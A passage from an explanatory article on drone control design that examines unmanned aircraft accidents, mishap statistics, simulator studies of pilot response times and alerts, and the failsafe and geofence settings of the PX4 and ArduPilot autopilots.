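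Extra controls created a similar hazard for the Orca, an eight-motor cargo drone made by Phoenix Wings. On 25 March 2025 a 39-kilogram Orca was flying towards a field beside a hospital in Coventry. A remote pilot controlled it from a station miles away, and a safety pilot waited at the field with a hand controller. As soon as the drone came within the hand controller's range, its motors stopped. It stalled at 60 metres and fell into a wood open to the public.

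AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) attributes the crash to someone leaving the safety pilot's controller on "disarm", the setting that removes power from the motors. Phoenix Wings had foreseen this mistake and designed the software to ignore a controller that was already on "disarm" when it came into range, until it was switched to "arm" and back. But in November 2024, an update added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches from the controller's signal. The filter defeated the protection, and the company had not retested that case before releasing the update.

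Disarming also disabled the parachute, which would otherwise have opened automatically when the drone descended faster than 2,000 feet per minute. Even in free fall, the drone would have dropped about five metres before reaching that speed, so the parachute would have opened below the 60 metres that Phoenix Wings recommends, though probably above the 40 metres that the parachute's maker specifies. The operator had not realised that disarming in flight would disable the parachute.

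The safety pilot was meant to give people more control. Phoenix Wings considers the role unnecessary and says no other Orca operator uses one. Giving another person authority over the motors has a drawback, because both pilots must keep their settings matched. This does not excuse the bug. The operator's new checklist requires the pilots to check each other's switch, which the old one did not.

### A taxi speed of 155 knots

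About eight months after the termination accident, another Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards and stopped on the runway. It then accelerated and ran off the side. Its nose gear collapsed, and the damage came to $5.3 million.

Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* attributes the accident to a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, about 180 miles per hour, while Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, attributes it to a software glitch. These descriptions can both be true, because the Global Hawk follows a mission plan that people prepare with planning software, and the plan contained the wrong speed. Nobody caught the error before the flight, and the onboard computer carried out the command.

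According to *Innovative Development*, the crew had cut the mission short, and the aircraft had landed using a contingency profile, a stored plan for abnormal situations. Planners have to prepare many of these profiles and crews seldom fly them, so an error in one can go unnoticed for a long time.

No aircraft needs to taxi at 155 knots. A software rule rejecting taxi speeds above, say, 30 knots would have prevented this accident without taking away any control the operator needed. The programme stopped all test flights until March 2000.

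### Changing consoles at Nogales and Patuxent River

The crash of a US border patrol Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, began when a console in the ground control station froze. The station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Either could fly the aircraft, so the pilot could move to the camera operator's console if the other failed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that this arrangement was hazardous because a control called the condition lever had different functions depending on which console was being used to fly the aircraft.

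| Position of the lever | Effect when flying the aircraft | Effect when operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle. The pilot was supposed to follow a checklist and move it forward before transferring control. Early on 25 April 2006, the pilot's console froze. The pilot hurriedly transferred control without following the checklist, and the engine stopped.

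The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console did not normally display engine data on its main screen. Engine warnings appeared on a lower screen, mixed with other warnings in no order of priority, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot and a technician suspected the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter to put the aircraft into lost link, expecting it to climb to 15,000 feet and circle while they worked out what was wrong.

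After its engine stopped, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and transponder to save its battery. Its automatic engine restart depended on the satellite link, and air traffic control used the transponder to track it. Unable to climb, the aircraft sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and hit the ground within 100 yards of a house. The NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had made much the same mistake with a similar aircraft but had restarted its engine.

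Under the lost-link plan, an aircraft that did not regain contact would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route, and the planners had not paid enough attention to what was on the ground below. One pilot set a lost-link height at take-off but did not know that it had to change as the aircraft moved into a new area.

The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor as the probable cause. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B. accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reports that most of the pilot's unmanned aircraft experience was on the Predator A, whose consoles had no condition lever to match. The instructor was supposed to be in the station but was in another building, and noticed immediately on arriving that the controls were in the wrong position.

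That evidence makes Nogales a case of human error, but equipment problems contributed to the error. Consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the flight, and nobody had found out why. After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer of control between consoles while their levers were in different positions. This would restrict the pilot only by preventing a transfer that could accidentally stop the engine.

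Changing stations can also help operators regain control of an aircraft. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if it lost its link, but it flew the other way and entered restricted airspace near Washington, DC, 23 miles from its base. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators regained control after moving to another ground control station.

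The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the helicopter's failure to follow its stored procedure, restricted flights and prepared a software change. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed to the error. While the link was down, the crew could not change the helicopter's course from the first station, so they needed the second.

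### A manual save at sea

The near-loss of a Royal Navy Peregrine, a 200-kilogram unmanned helicopter, supports keeping a manual mode. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) reports that the aircraft was hovering autonomously at 60 feet behind HMS Lancaster, at the end of a patrol over the Gulf of Oman, when a computer error sent it towards the sea. Lieutenant Commander Adrian Hill noticed the descent "almost out of the corner of my eye", pressed three buttons in the right order and pushed the controls to full climb. The helicopter came within one or two feet of the water, and Hill then landed it by hand.

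Hill could see the aircraft directly, and the crew were already in position to land it manually. An operator watching a delayed video feed, or busy with another task, would probably have lost the aircraft. A fall from 60 feet takes about two seconds. The three-button sequence guards against someone taking manual control by accident, but it also used up some of that time.

Amazon's operators could not have saved the drones at Pendleton in the same way, because a multirotor cannot fly with its motors off. The Peregrine still had a working rotor and accepted manual commands. A manual mode is therefore most useful when the fault lies in the autopilot, the aircraft still has power and a trained person is already watching. These conditions are common during ship landings but rare on long delivery routes.

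### Human error in mishap statistics

Human error is more prominent in studies of many accidents than these individual cases might suggest. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable reviewed 221 mishaps involving US military unmanned aircraft over ten years and found human causes in 133 (60 per cent). They sorted the causes using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers what the operator did, the conditions at the time, supervision and the wider organisation.

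A mishap can therefore count as human error even if the operator's action was only the last of several causes. In the Air Force mishaps, one of the best predictors of an unsafe act was the "technological environment", which includes the design of displays, controls and automation. The Nogales accident would count as both human error and a problem with the consoles under this scheme.

Williams, who later made the inventory of control interfaces, reviewed military accident records for the FAA in 2004. Human factors were involved in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the aircraft. For most types, electrical and mechanical failures caused more accidents than human error. Williams concluded that an analysis of the interfaces and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents.

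These percentages are shares of accidents, so they do not measure how often operators make mistakes. For example, a fleet might have 100 crashes, 40 from human error and 60 from engine failure. If a better engine prevented 45 of the engine crashes, human error would account for 40 of the remaining 55. Its share would rise from 40 to 73 per cent, although the operators flew exactly as before.

Classification can further obscure the causes of accidents. In February 2025, Amazon tested how an MK30 would cope with obstacles during a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30, which detected the drone, descended and hit the cart. After coming to rest, the MK30 made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) lists the probable cause as the unmanned aircraft system's failure to keep clear of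 an obstacle, but codes the finding as "Aircraft control - Pilot". A researcher who counted only the codes would include this crash among those attributed to pilots.

On 3 August 2006, a Predator pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada meant to retract the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The aircraft crashed, at a cost of about $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Requiring a second confirmation before an engine shutdown in flight might have prevented the crash. The same requirement would have delayed WK050's crew when they cut their engine, though a pause might also have prevented that crash.

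The clearest statistical evidence against manual control comes from landings. In Williams's data, landing errors made up about half of the human-factors accidents for the Hunter and about two thirds for the Pioneer, both of which pilots landed by hand. The Shadow had an automatic landing system, and 21 per cent of its accidents involved human factors, the lowest share of any aircraft type.

This favours automatic landing but does not show by how much. Automation replaces pilots' mistakes with equipment failures, which appear in a different column of the table. A fair comparison would need crashes per landing for each method, on similar runways and in similar weather. It would also have to account for landings that crews fly by hand because the automatic system has failed, which are harder than normal ones.

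### Accidents that never enter the record

Investigations start after something goes wrong, so accident records contain few cases where software prevented a crash. Suppose a fleet loses its data link on 200 flights. The automatic return brings 196 aircraft home, and four climb into an obstacle. The accident records would include the four crashes caused by the automatic return but none of the 196 recoveries. Someone who read only those records might recommend removing the function, even if half of the recovered aircraft would have crashed without it.

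The same bias hides good decisions by operators. When a crew notices an odd reading, leaves the cloud and lands early, there is usually a logbook entry but no public report. Hill's save became public because the Navy gave him an award for it.

Reporting thresholds exclude more cases. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) describes the agency's duty to investigate every civil aviation accident, but the Waco cable strike did not qualify. The NTSB called it a "non-action event" because the drone suffered only propeller damage and landed safely. Amazon reported the strike, which is one of the few cases in the public record of a failsafe working. If the contingent landing had failed, the NTSB would probably have opened a full investigation.

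Investigations are much better at explaining how an accident happened than at measuring how often it might happen again. The Coventry flight data showed that a filter had defeated the switch protection. This justified a fix after only one crash, but did not establish whether safety pilots do more good than harm across all Orca flights.

Test flights add some of the successful flights missing from accident records, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of flights. Amazon put the MK30 through more than 6,300 test flights. If a drone completes n flights without a failure, a standard rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Even a perfect record over 6,300 flights would be compatible with a rate as high as one failure in 2,100 flights. At the 500 million deliveries a year that Amazon wants to reach by 2030, that rate would mean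 about 240,000 failures a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot establish that. An update to safety-critical software also makes earlier flights weaker evidence, as the cases of the two drones at Pendleton and the Orca showed.

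## Simulator experiments and pilots' own reports

In a simulator, researchers can put several pilots in the same situation, change one part of the control station and measure how their performance changes. Accident records don't show how a pilot would have done with different controls. Pilots' own reports cover problems that researchers didn't think to simulate.

### Three ways to obey an air traffic controller

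When a controller tells a remote pilot to turn left onto a heading of 120 degrees, a pilot who flies by waypoints has to edit the route first, whereas a pilot on board can just turn. In a NASA experiment, Conrad Rorie and Lisa Fern compared three control modes for carrying out controllers' instructions: waypoints, on-screen autopilot settings, and a stick and throttle. Pilots used each mode to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft in civil airspace. *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, gives the average times.

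| Control mode | Time to begin an entry | Time to make the entry | Total time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 6 s | 33 s | 54 s |
| Autopilot settings | 1 s | 9 s | 31 s |
| Stick and throttle | 4 s | 1 s | 27 s |

At 50 metres per second, an aircraft flies 1,350 metres in the extra 27 seconds that pilots took with waypoints. They spent most of that extra time editing the route. With the autopilot settings, they took no more than four seconds longer than with the stick, so a pilot can give up manual control and still respond almost as quickly.

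The experiment tested only one design of each mode. A better waypoint editor might have cut the 33 seconds considerably, and Fern and colleagues consider the design of an interface more important than the mode. They don't report the number of pilots or how much their times varied, so the order of the three modes is more reliable than the exact times.

A slow response may not matter in routine traffic. In an earlier simulation in the same programme, controllers said that remote pilots complied immediately and appropriately, and that unmanned aircraft needed special handling no more than a quarter of the time, much as crewed aircraft do. Another simulation compared three lost-link procedures and an automatic emergency landing with a normal flight. Safety, efficiency and the controllers' workload did not differ significantly, but controllers preferred procedures that kept the aircraft close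 to its expected path or gave them time to move other traffic.

### Collision alerts and automatic responses

Pilots have much less time when another aircraft is on a collision course. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which issues commands to climb or descend, and pilots have five seconds to respond. Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, tested whether remote pilots could respond that quickly. Six licensed pilots, none of whom reported having flown unmanned aircraft before, each flew four 45-minute missions in simulated airspace around Los Angeles, with a different level of automation each time.

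| Level of automation | What the pilot did after an alert | Average response | Alerts obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manual" | Selected the next waypoint, typed a new height and confirmed it | 10.8 s | 74% |
| "Knobs" | Entered a new height in a quick-access panel | 12.2 s | 64% |
| Management by exception | Accepted or rejected a height change proposed by the software | 3.5 s | 90% |
| Fully automated | Nothing, because the software changed the height | Not measured | Not measured |

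"Manual" here meant that pilots edited waypoints, and none flew with a stick. Pilots took, on average, more than twice the five seconds allowed in both modes where they entered the height themselves. A satellite link could add as much as two seconds.

Management by exception did better partly because the software changed the height itself if the pilot did not answer within five seconds. No response could therefore take longer than five seconds, and some of the 90 per cent came from the software acting alone. The pilot and software together were faster, but the experiment can't show how much faster the pilots themselves became.

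Pilots using the quick-access panel, which was meant to save time, were no faster than those editing waypoints. Pilots found both methods too slow and sometimes started changing course before an alert came. They did this in 42 per cent of responses with the panel and 6 per cent under management by exception. Acting early can save time, but a pilot who has already begun to climb may then be told to descend.

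Some pilots ignored an alert because they did not expect a collision, while others turned instead of climbing or typed the wrong height. Non-compliance therefore included both deliberate decisions and mistakes. Even the lowest compliance figure, 64 per cent, is above the 41 to 59 per cent that Kenny and Fern cite from a study of crewed aircraft. Pilots on board may ignore an alert if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, an option that a remote pilot lacks.

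Kenny and Fern conclude that the operator should be able to override the software, partly because they found a lower workload under management by exception than under full automation. Their data hardly support that reason. On a ten-point scale, physical workload was 2.2 under management by exception and 2.3 under full automation, and time pressure was higher under management by exception, at 4.4 against 3.9. A better reason for an override is that software can act on false data, as it did on the Watchkeeper WK042.

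### Alerts that busy pilots missed

Remote pilots cannot look out of a window, so they depend on a traffic display that shows nearby aircraft as symbols on a map. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues tested four versions of the display on twelve serving RQ-4 pilots. Pilots responded faster overall when the display gave them more advanced information for choosing a manoeuvre. Moving the traffic symbols from a separate screen onto the main map made no significant difference.

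In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, Rorie and Fern (2015) tested four displays with nine pilots. They attribute much of the benefit of advanced displays to software that suggests a single manoeuvre and fills it in for the pilot to send. This saves time but makes it easier to approve a manoeuvre without checking it.

Pilots in such experiments know that another aircraft will soon appear. In one earlier FAA test, every pilot faced 32 encounters that all required a manoeuvre. In *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, Williams (2019) tried to make encounters less expected. Thirty-two pilots spent about 45 minutes finding and photographing simulated forest fires with a zoom camera. Five other aircraft set off alerts during the mission, and two came close enough to require a manoeuvre.

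Half the pilots had a basic traffic display, and half had one that also marked headings and heights to avoid. Half of each group had an alert box directly in front of them in addition to the alerts on the traffic display. Each pilot met one of the two dangerous aircraft with the alert sound on and the other with it off. The table shows how many pilots in each group of eight failed to stay "well clear", which means roughly 4,000 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically from the other aircraft.

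| Traffic display | Alert box | Sound off | Sound on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Basic | Yes | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| With manoeuvre guidance | No | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| With manoeuvre guidance | Yes | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Sound made the largest difference. Pilots lost separation in 28 per cent of encounters with it on and 66 per cent with it off. The pilot never noticed the alert in five encounters, all with neither sound nor an alert box. When the sound was off, the box cut the average response time from 52 seconds to 28. A pilot concentrating on a camera picture may therefore need a warning beside that picture, even if the same warning is on another screen.

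With guidance and sound, three of the eight pilots who had the alert box lost separation, compared with none of the eight without it. The box is unlikely to have made them worse, and chance is a simpler explanation with groups this small.

Even with the sound on, pilots took an average of 21 seconds to start the manoeuvre after the alert. In 50 of the 64 encounters, they first radioed the controller for permission, and a faster control mode would not shorten that conversation. Williams recommends training pilots to manoeuvre as soon as an alert reaches its highest level, even if they are still talking to the controller.

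Williams concludes that manoeuvre guidance still works when pilots are busy, and that the existing alert times don't need to change. Real missions might be harder than the simulated one, since 22 of the 32 pilots rated the photography task easy. The pilots had also practised responding to traffic alerts shortly beforehand.

### How delay causes over-correction

Suppose a drone is 10 metres to the right of where its pilot wants it. The pilot moves it left at a speed proportional to the error on the screen, starting at 5 metres per second. If there is no delay, the drone slows as it gets closer and settles in the intended position.

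The drone reaches the right place after two seconds, but with a total delay of two seconds, the pilot's commands are still based on an error of 10 metres. The drone keeps moving and ends up 5 metres too far left. The next correction takes it about 2.4 metres too far right, and the swings gradually die out. The drone overshoots because each picture is out of date, even though the pilot corrects sensibly for what it shows.

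The rate at which the error changes is

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ),

where *x* is the error, *k* is how strongly the pilot corrects and *τ* is the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time. The result depends on *k* multiplied by *τ*. Below about 0.37 the drone does not overshoot. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots but settles, and above 1.57 the swings keep growing. In the example, *k* is 0.5 per second, so the pilot loses control of the drone's position when the delay exceeds about 3.1 seconds.

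The pilot can avoid overshooting by correcting more gently. With a two-second delay, this means starting the correction at no more than about 1.8 metres per second instead of 5, which may be too slow to counter gusts beside a bridge. A real aircraft also takes time to accelerate, which adds to the lag, so the safe delay is shorter than this simple model gives.

Onboard software can correct much more strongly because it measures the aircraft's motion almost immediately. If the pilot sends a target position instead of a speed, the drone starts two seconds late but does not swing from side to side. This works as long as the target is still correct when the command arrives. In collision avoidance, the target may be wrong by then because the other aircraft keeps moving.

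The Tabassum and Bai study of delayed control addressed this problem with a computer model of a pilot instead of human participants. In its baseline, onboard software took over whenever a pilot's command was missing. The alternative system used the precalculated waiting times and took over only if the safe wait was under four seconds or if it predicted a loss of separation.

Most safe waits were between 5 and 10 seconds, though some were as long as 40. Waits were shorter when the aircraft met head-on than when one overtook the other. When delays varied around an average of about five seconds, the software took over for lack of a command 88 per cent less often if it waited.

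Waiting also had a small drawback. The share of sampled flight positions at which the aircraft had lost separation rose by about 19 per cent, although fewer encounters had any loss at all. Tabassum and Bai classed the risk as "remote" in every set-up, but they calculated it by dividing this share by the total hours simulated. Simulating the same encounters twice would therefore halve the result, although the actual risk would be unchanged. This makes the "remote" rating unhelpful, though the results are still useful for comparing set-ups.

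About 98 per cent of the encounters with lost separation involved a fast aircraft turning towards the unmanned one. These encounters leave little time to wait, so it is better for the onboard software to act immediately. Waiting for a human pilot may leave the software even less time, since Williams's pilots needed 21 seconds with the sound on. However, those pilots received alerts earlier in an encounter, while the waiting times in this study applied only within about 1.5 kilometres. A pilot who responds to an early alert can still choose the manoeuvre, and the software can act if no command arrives in time.

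### One supervisor with three aircraft

These response times come from pilots who each controlled one aircraft. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) explains that NASA's early research on collision avoidance assumed one aircraft per pilot. Operators hoping to carry more cargo with fewer pilots want one person to supervise several aircraft.

*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA and Wisk, which is developing autonomous passenger aircraft, simulated one supervisor overseeing three aircraft. The aircraft followed set routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. Supervisors at Wisk's laboratory talked to air traffic controllers in a NASA simulator, who handled the flights alongside conventional traffic using existing procedures. The exercise included routine flights and planned emergencies.

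The researchers measured how quickly supervisors replied to controllers, how long tasks waited and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload on two scales. On NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. On the Bedford scale, they rate how much capacity they have left for other tasks.

Ryan reports no results. The measures could show whether supervisors had trouble keeping up, but to attribute that trouble to the number of aircraft, the researchers would need to compare the same supervisors with one, two and three aircraft. Testing the effect of a software assistant requires a similar comparison. Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in a simulated wildfire mission, where operators controlled several small drones with and without an assistant.

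Low workload ratings could also be misleading. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour may report plenty of spare capacity but react slowly when something goes wrong. Howe lists complacency and slower reactions among the drawbacks of automation.

The control interface matters more when one person has several aircraft. Suppose one person supervises three aircraft, and each needs a new instruction every five minutes on average, at random times. If entering an instruction takes 40 seconds, there is about a 25 per cent chance that when one aircraft needs an instruction, at least one of the other two already needs attention. If it takes 10 seconds, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. But a storm or a failed radio link can affect all three aircraft at once, and average workload is a poor guide to how the supervisor would cope.

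### What remote pilots complain about

Howe, a NASA test pilot, lists five main deficiencies in unmanned aircraft: no design standard for ground stations, poor command interfaces on highly automated aircraft, limited ability to see traffic and landmarks, missing physical and sound cues, and no depth perception.

The complaint about command interfaces mostly concerns text boxes. A box for a critical command can look identical to one for a routine command. A text box may also accept hundreds of entries, while a three-position knob allows only three. The pilot can't feel which box is active and has to look back and forth between keyboard and screen to check the entry. Howe recommends highlighting critical boxes and adding a second step before critical commands take effect.

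Physical controls can also lead to mistakes. The Predator pilot at Creech reached for the landing gear switch and shut off the engine. Confirmation steps would help with either kind of control, but if routine commands also require them, pilots may learn to confirm everything without reading it.

Howe based the list of deficiencies on personal experience and a small survey of military operators, testers and former manufacturers' pilots. Most of this evidence concerned medium and large aircraft with console-style stations. The list is therefore good evidence of what troubles experienced pilots of such aircraft, but it doesn't show how often each deficiency causes an error. Pilots of small drones might give a different list.

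*Handling Qualities Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (McLean, 2023) describes interviews with eleven qualified operators of the MQ-4C Triton, a US Navy surveillance aircraft developed from the Global Hawk. The operators command it by mouse and keyboard and cannot take direct control, which McLean describes as being "in command not in control".

One operator described setting a height of 39,000 feet and then clicking on the map to send the aircraft to a waypoint. The waypoint had a stored height of 50,000 feet, which replaced the operator's setting. The operator might learn of the change only when air traffic control reported that the aircraft was 10,000 feet too high. Both commands worked as designed, but the screen design allowed a command for changing direction to also change the height.

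The software's choice of manoeuvre also surprised operators. When commanded to climb while flying at its most economical speed, the Triton may first descend to gain speed. It may turn left when the operator expects a right turn, because the left turn is one degree shorter. One operator called it the "world's worst flight lead", meaning an aircraft whose turns are hard for others to anticipate.

Operators also complained that they could not adjust the bank angle. One who had flown in a 150-knot crosswind with bank limited to 15 degrees said that a downwind turn could carry the aircraft 14 miles and out of its permitted airspace. A rough calculation supports this. At the RQ-4D's 350 knots, a half turn at 15 degrees takes about three and a half minutes, during which the wind alone moves the aircraft about 10 miles.

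Warnings could be as confusing as commands. One operator said a single major failure could set off 30 cautions and warnings. Another said the screen described a safety pin by the state of an electrical relay instead of showing whether the pin was in or out. These reports complicate Howe's proposal to replace missing vibration and engine noise with new signals. Howe also warns against adding too many, and an operator already facing 30 warnings would gain little from another sound.

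All eleven interviewees had at least 1,000 hours in crewed naval aircraft, which may explain some of their surprise. An operator trained only on the Triton might expect it to descend before a climb, though the unintended height change would be dangerous for any operator. McLean asks how pilots and people without flying experience would differ in judging such aircraft. The interviews can't show this, but designers could test both groups on the commands the interviewees described.

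### Reports of individual incidents

A pilot's account can also reveal faults outside the control station. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) uses the pilot's accident form and further enquiries to investigate the loss of a 25-kilogram-class drone helicopter near Onllwyn, Wales, on 17 March 2025. The operator had fitted a new transponder, a radio that broadcasts the drone's position to other aircraft, and was testing how the drone responded to crossing a geofence.

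During the flight, the control unit reported several radio failures, which cleared by themselves. The drone switched to automatic return, and as it began to land, the pilot commanded it to resume its route. Its control mode then changed to altitude hold without a command, and error messages appeared. The mode changed again by itself, and the drone fell and burned.

The manufacturer later found that when the radio modem lost its connection, the drone held the last values it had received. On the accident flight, the values changed in different ways, which suggested interference. The 250-watt transponder was the likely source, although the fire prevented a test of the aircraft. A failsafe triggered by loss of the link gives little protection against false commands received over that link.

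The operator had noticed connection problems during ground tests that day and had made several changes that seemed to fix them. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, republished the case with comments from its advisory board. The board said the transponder was far more powerful than necessary and more testing elsewhere first would have been worthwhile. The operator chose a 20-watt replacement transponder for the remaining aircraft.

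Investigators never hear about many smaller problems. To find them, Alan Hobbs, Colleen Cardoza and Cynthia Null asked remote pilots to recall hazardous situations and errors from their own flights. They met the pilots in groups of two or three, according to ASASI's *HF of RPAS* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. The method dates from the 1940s, when researchers asked pilots about their mistakes and found that many came from poor cockpit design. That work led to standard cockpit layouts.

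The presentation gives a rule of thumb that for each major accident there are 10 minor accidents, 30 reportable incidents and 600 minor events. These figures are unsuitable for estimating the risk of a particular drone, but they show why it is worth asking pilots, since a design fault may cause many harmless surprises before it causes a crash.

In small groups, pilots can remind each other of similar events, but one pilot's story can also influence another's. Pilots may forget routine problems or leave out embarrassing mistakes. The study was originally meant to test whether the method was feasible and to find ways to improve design, procedures and training, so it did not need a representative sample.

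### From a pilot's complaint to an experiment

Pilots' reports draw on far more flying than most experiments do. Kenny and Fern's six pilots flew a total of 18 hours in the main missions. A problem that occurs once in 100 hours would have about a 17 per cent chance of appearing in that time. Six of McLean's eleven operators had each flown the Triton for more than 200 hours. Together they would have met the same problem at least about 12 times, though some might not have noticed or remembered it.

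Those 12 events would still not give a reliable rate, because the operators volunteered, nobody recorded each event when it happened, and people remember frightening flights more easily than uneventful ones. If ten operators describe the same problem, it could be common, or they could all have heard about one memorable flight.

Researchers could measure the Triton's height problem by asking operators to hold one height while flying to a waypoint set to a different one. Half would use the existing screen, and half would see a prompt to choose which height to keep. The stages that Fern and colleagues describe for timing a response to a controller would suit this test, because they separate the pilot's first entry from the final correct one. If researchers measured only the time to send a command, the existing screen might look better, because operators who didn't notice the wrong height would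 have no prompt to answer.

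## Built-in flight restrictions on drones in service

The software on an ordinary small drone is much simpler than a Triton's, but it can also prevent takeoff, stop the drone in mid-air or fly it home without a command. The owner chooses most of the rules for these actions on some drones, while on others the manufacturer chooses them and can change them after the sale.

Built-in flight restrictions are easiest to examine in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots used by hobbyists, researchers and many small manufacturers, because their developers publish the code and document the settings.

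### Checks on the ground and in the air

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists conditions that can keep the motors from starting, such as a low battery, sensor readings outside set limits or an overloaded processor. The owner can also require a stored mission, a working Remote ID transmitter (which broadcasts the drone's identity) or permission from a separate computer, though all three requirements are off by default. An organisation can use the last one to block its own pilots' flights.

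An optional PX4 failsafe sends a drone in flight home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. This is better than using a fixed battery percentage, because a drone two kilometres away has to turn back earlier than one overhead. With some batteries, however, PX4 can't estimate the remaining flight time until the owner enters the battery's capacity. Without that estimate, the failsafe never triggers and the pilot gets no warning.

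PX4 also restricts how the pilot can stop the motors. In its more automated modes, it ignores the disarm switch during flight, which guards against the kind of mistake that brought down the Orca in Coventry. A separate kill switch stops the motors at once in any mode. The pilot can reverse this within five seconds, but a drone falling from 60 metres hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds.

### Losing the controller's signal

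Suppose a multirotor is flying away from its pilot at 10 metres per second when the hand controller's signal fails. The owner has set a half-second timeout, a five-second wait and then a return home. PX4 then takes these steps.

| Time since the last signal | What the drone does | How the pilot can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | Flies on with the last stick position, covering 5 m | Not by hand controller |
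| 0.5 to 5.5 s | Stops and hovers | By switching modes, but not by moving the sticks |
| After 5.5 s | Climbs if necessary, flies home and lands | By switching modes, or usually by moving the sticks |

Switching modes requires a working link, either a restored controller signal or a separate connection to a ground control station. Once the return begins, a quick stick movement normally gives control back to the pilot, though, according to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, some failsafe states prevent this. Holding the stick in one position has no effect, so a pilot who is already pushing it fully to one side when the link recovers has to move it again.

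The timeout has to be short because the drone is still following an old command during it. The waiting time can be longer, especially on long-range flights, so that a brief dropout doesn't end the mission.

The drone may also be unable to carry out the planned action. Returning requires a valid position. If the drone has lost that too, PX4 tries to land it, and if there is no position estimate at all, the drone descends. When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action. For example, if an owner chooses a return for a lost controller and a landing for a lost ground station, a drone that loses both lands where it is, even over water.

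A drone running ArduPilot, by contrast, stays in its failsafe mode after the signal comes back, according to the software's *Radio Failsafe* documentation. To resume the earlier mode, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back. This prevents an intermittent link from repeatedly changing what the drone does, but a pilot who doesn't know the rule may think the controller still isn't working.

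Either autopilot can respond to a lost control signal only if it detects the loss. Some cheap receivers keep sending the last stick positions after the signal fails, so ArduPilot cannot detect that the pilot has lost control. The Velos helicopter's radio similarly held old values before the helicopter crashed in Wales.

### One return that helps and one that hits a tree

A pilot surveying farmland with a PX4 drone drops and breaks the controller while the drone is 40 metres up and 600 metres away. The drone hovers for five seconds, climbs to PX4's default return height of 60 metres and flies home in a straight line. At 10 metres per second the trip takes a minute, and the drone lands where it took off. If the software had only made it land on the spot, the drone could have come down on a road or in standing crops. Hovering until the signal returned would have drained the battery.

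In another flight, a pilot takes an ArduPilot drone over a row of 25-metre trees and down to 8 metres on the far side to film a pond. The trees block the radio signal, which triggers the failsafe. The drone climbs to 15 metres, the default minimum in ArduPilot's *RTL Mode*, then flies straight towards the pilot and hits the trees 10 metres below their tops. The trees both trigger the failsafe and obstruct the return, as the bridge deck did when it blocked the SkyRanger's GPS.

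The pilot could have prevented this by setting a return height of 35 metres before take-off, provided no lower altitude fence was enabled. ArduPilot keeps the return below any altitude fence the owner has enabled, so a drone with a 20-metre fence, set to keep a beginner's flights low, would still fly into the same trees. ArduPilot can plan a path around obstacles, but the owner has to enable this and fit a suitable sensor.

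The return height is also inexact, because ArduPilot measures height mainly by air pressure, which changes with the weather. Near sea level, pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb. If the weather lowers the pressure by half a hectopascal during the flight, the drone flies about 4 metres lower than its software calculates.

PX4's default of 60 metres would have cleared the trees, but it would be a poor choice under a low flight path near an airfield. No default height suits every site, and only the operator can check the site, which has to happen before the link is lost.

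### Geofences that the owner draws

The simplest PX4 geofence is a cylinder around the take-off point. The owner sets its radius and height and chooses what happens at the boundary, from a warning to flight termination. PX4 disables flight termination by default because it is dangerous.

The fence triggers only after the drone has crossed it. A drone flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs another 24 metres to stop. The development version of PX4 therefore adds an optional inner fence, which can make the drone hover before it reaches the outer one. Its documentation recommends a margin between the two of at least the stopping distance, plus an allowance for tailwind and position errors. The pilot can switch modes and take over at the inner fence, but the outer fence still applies.

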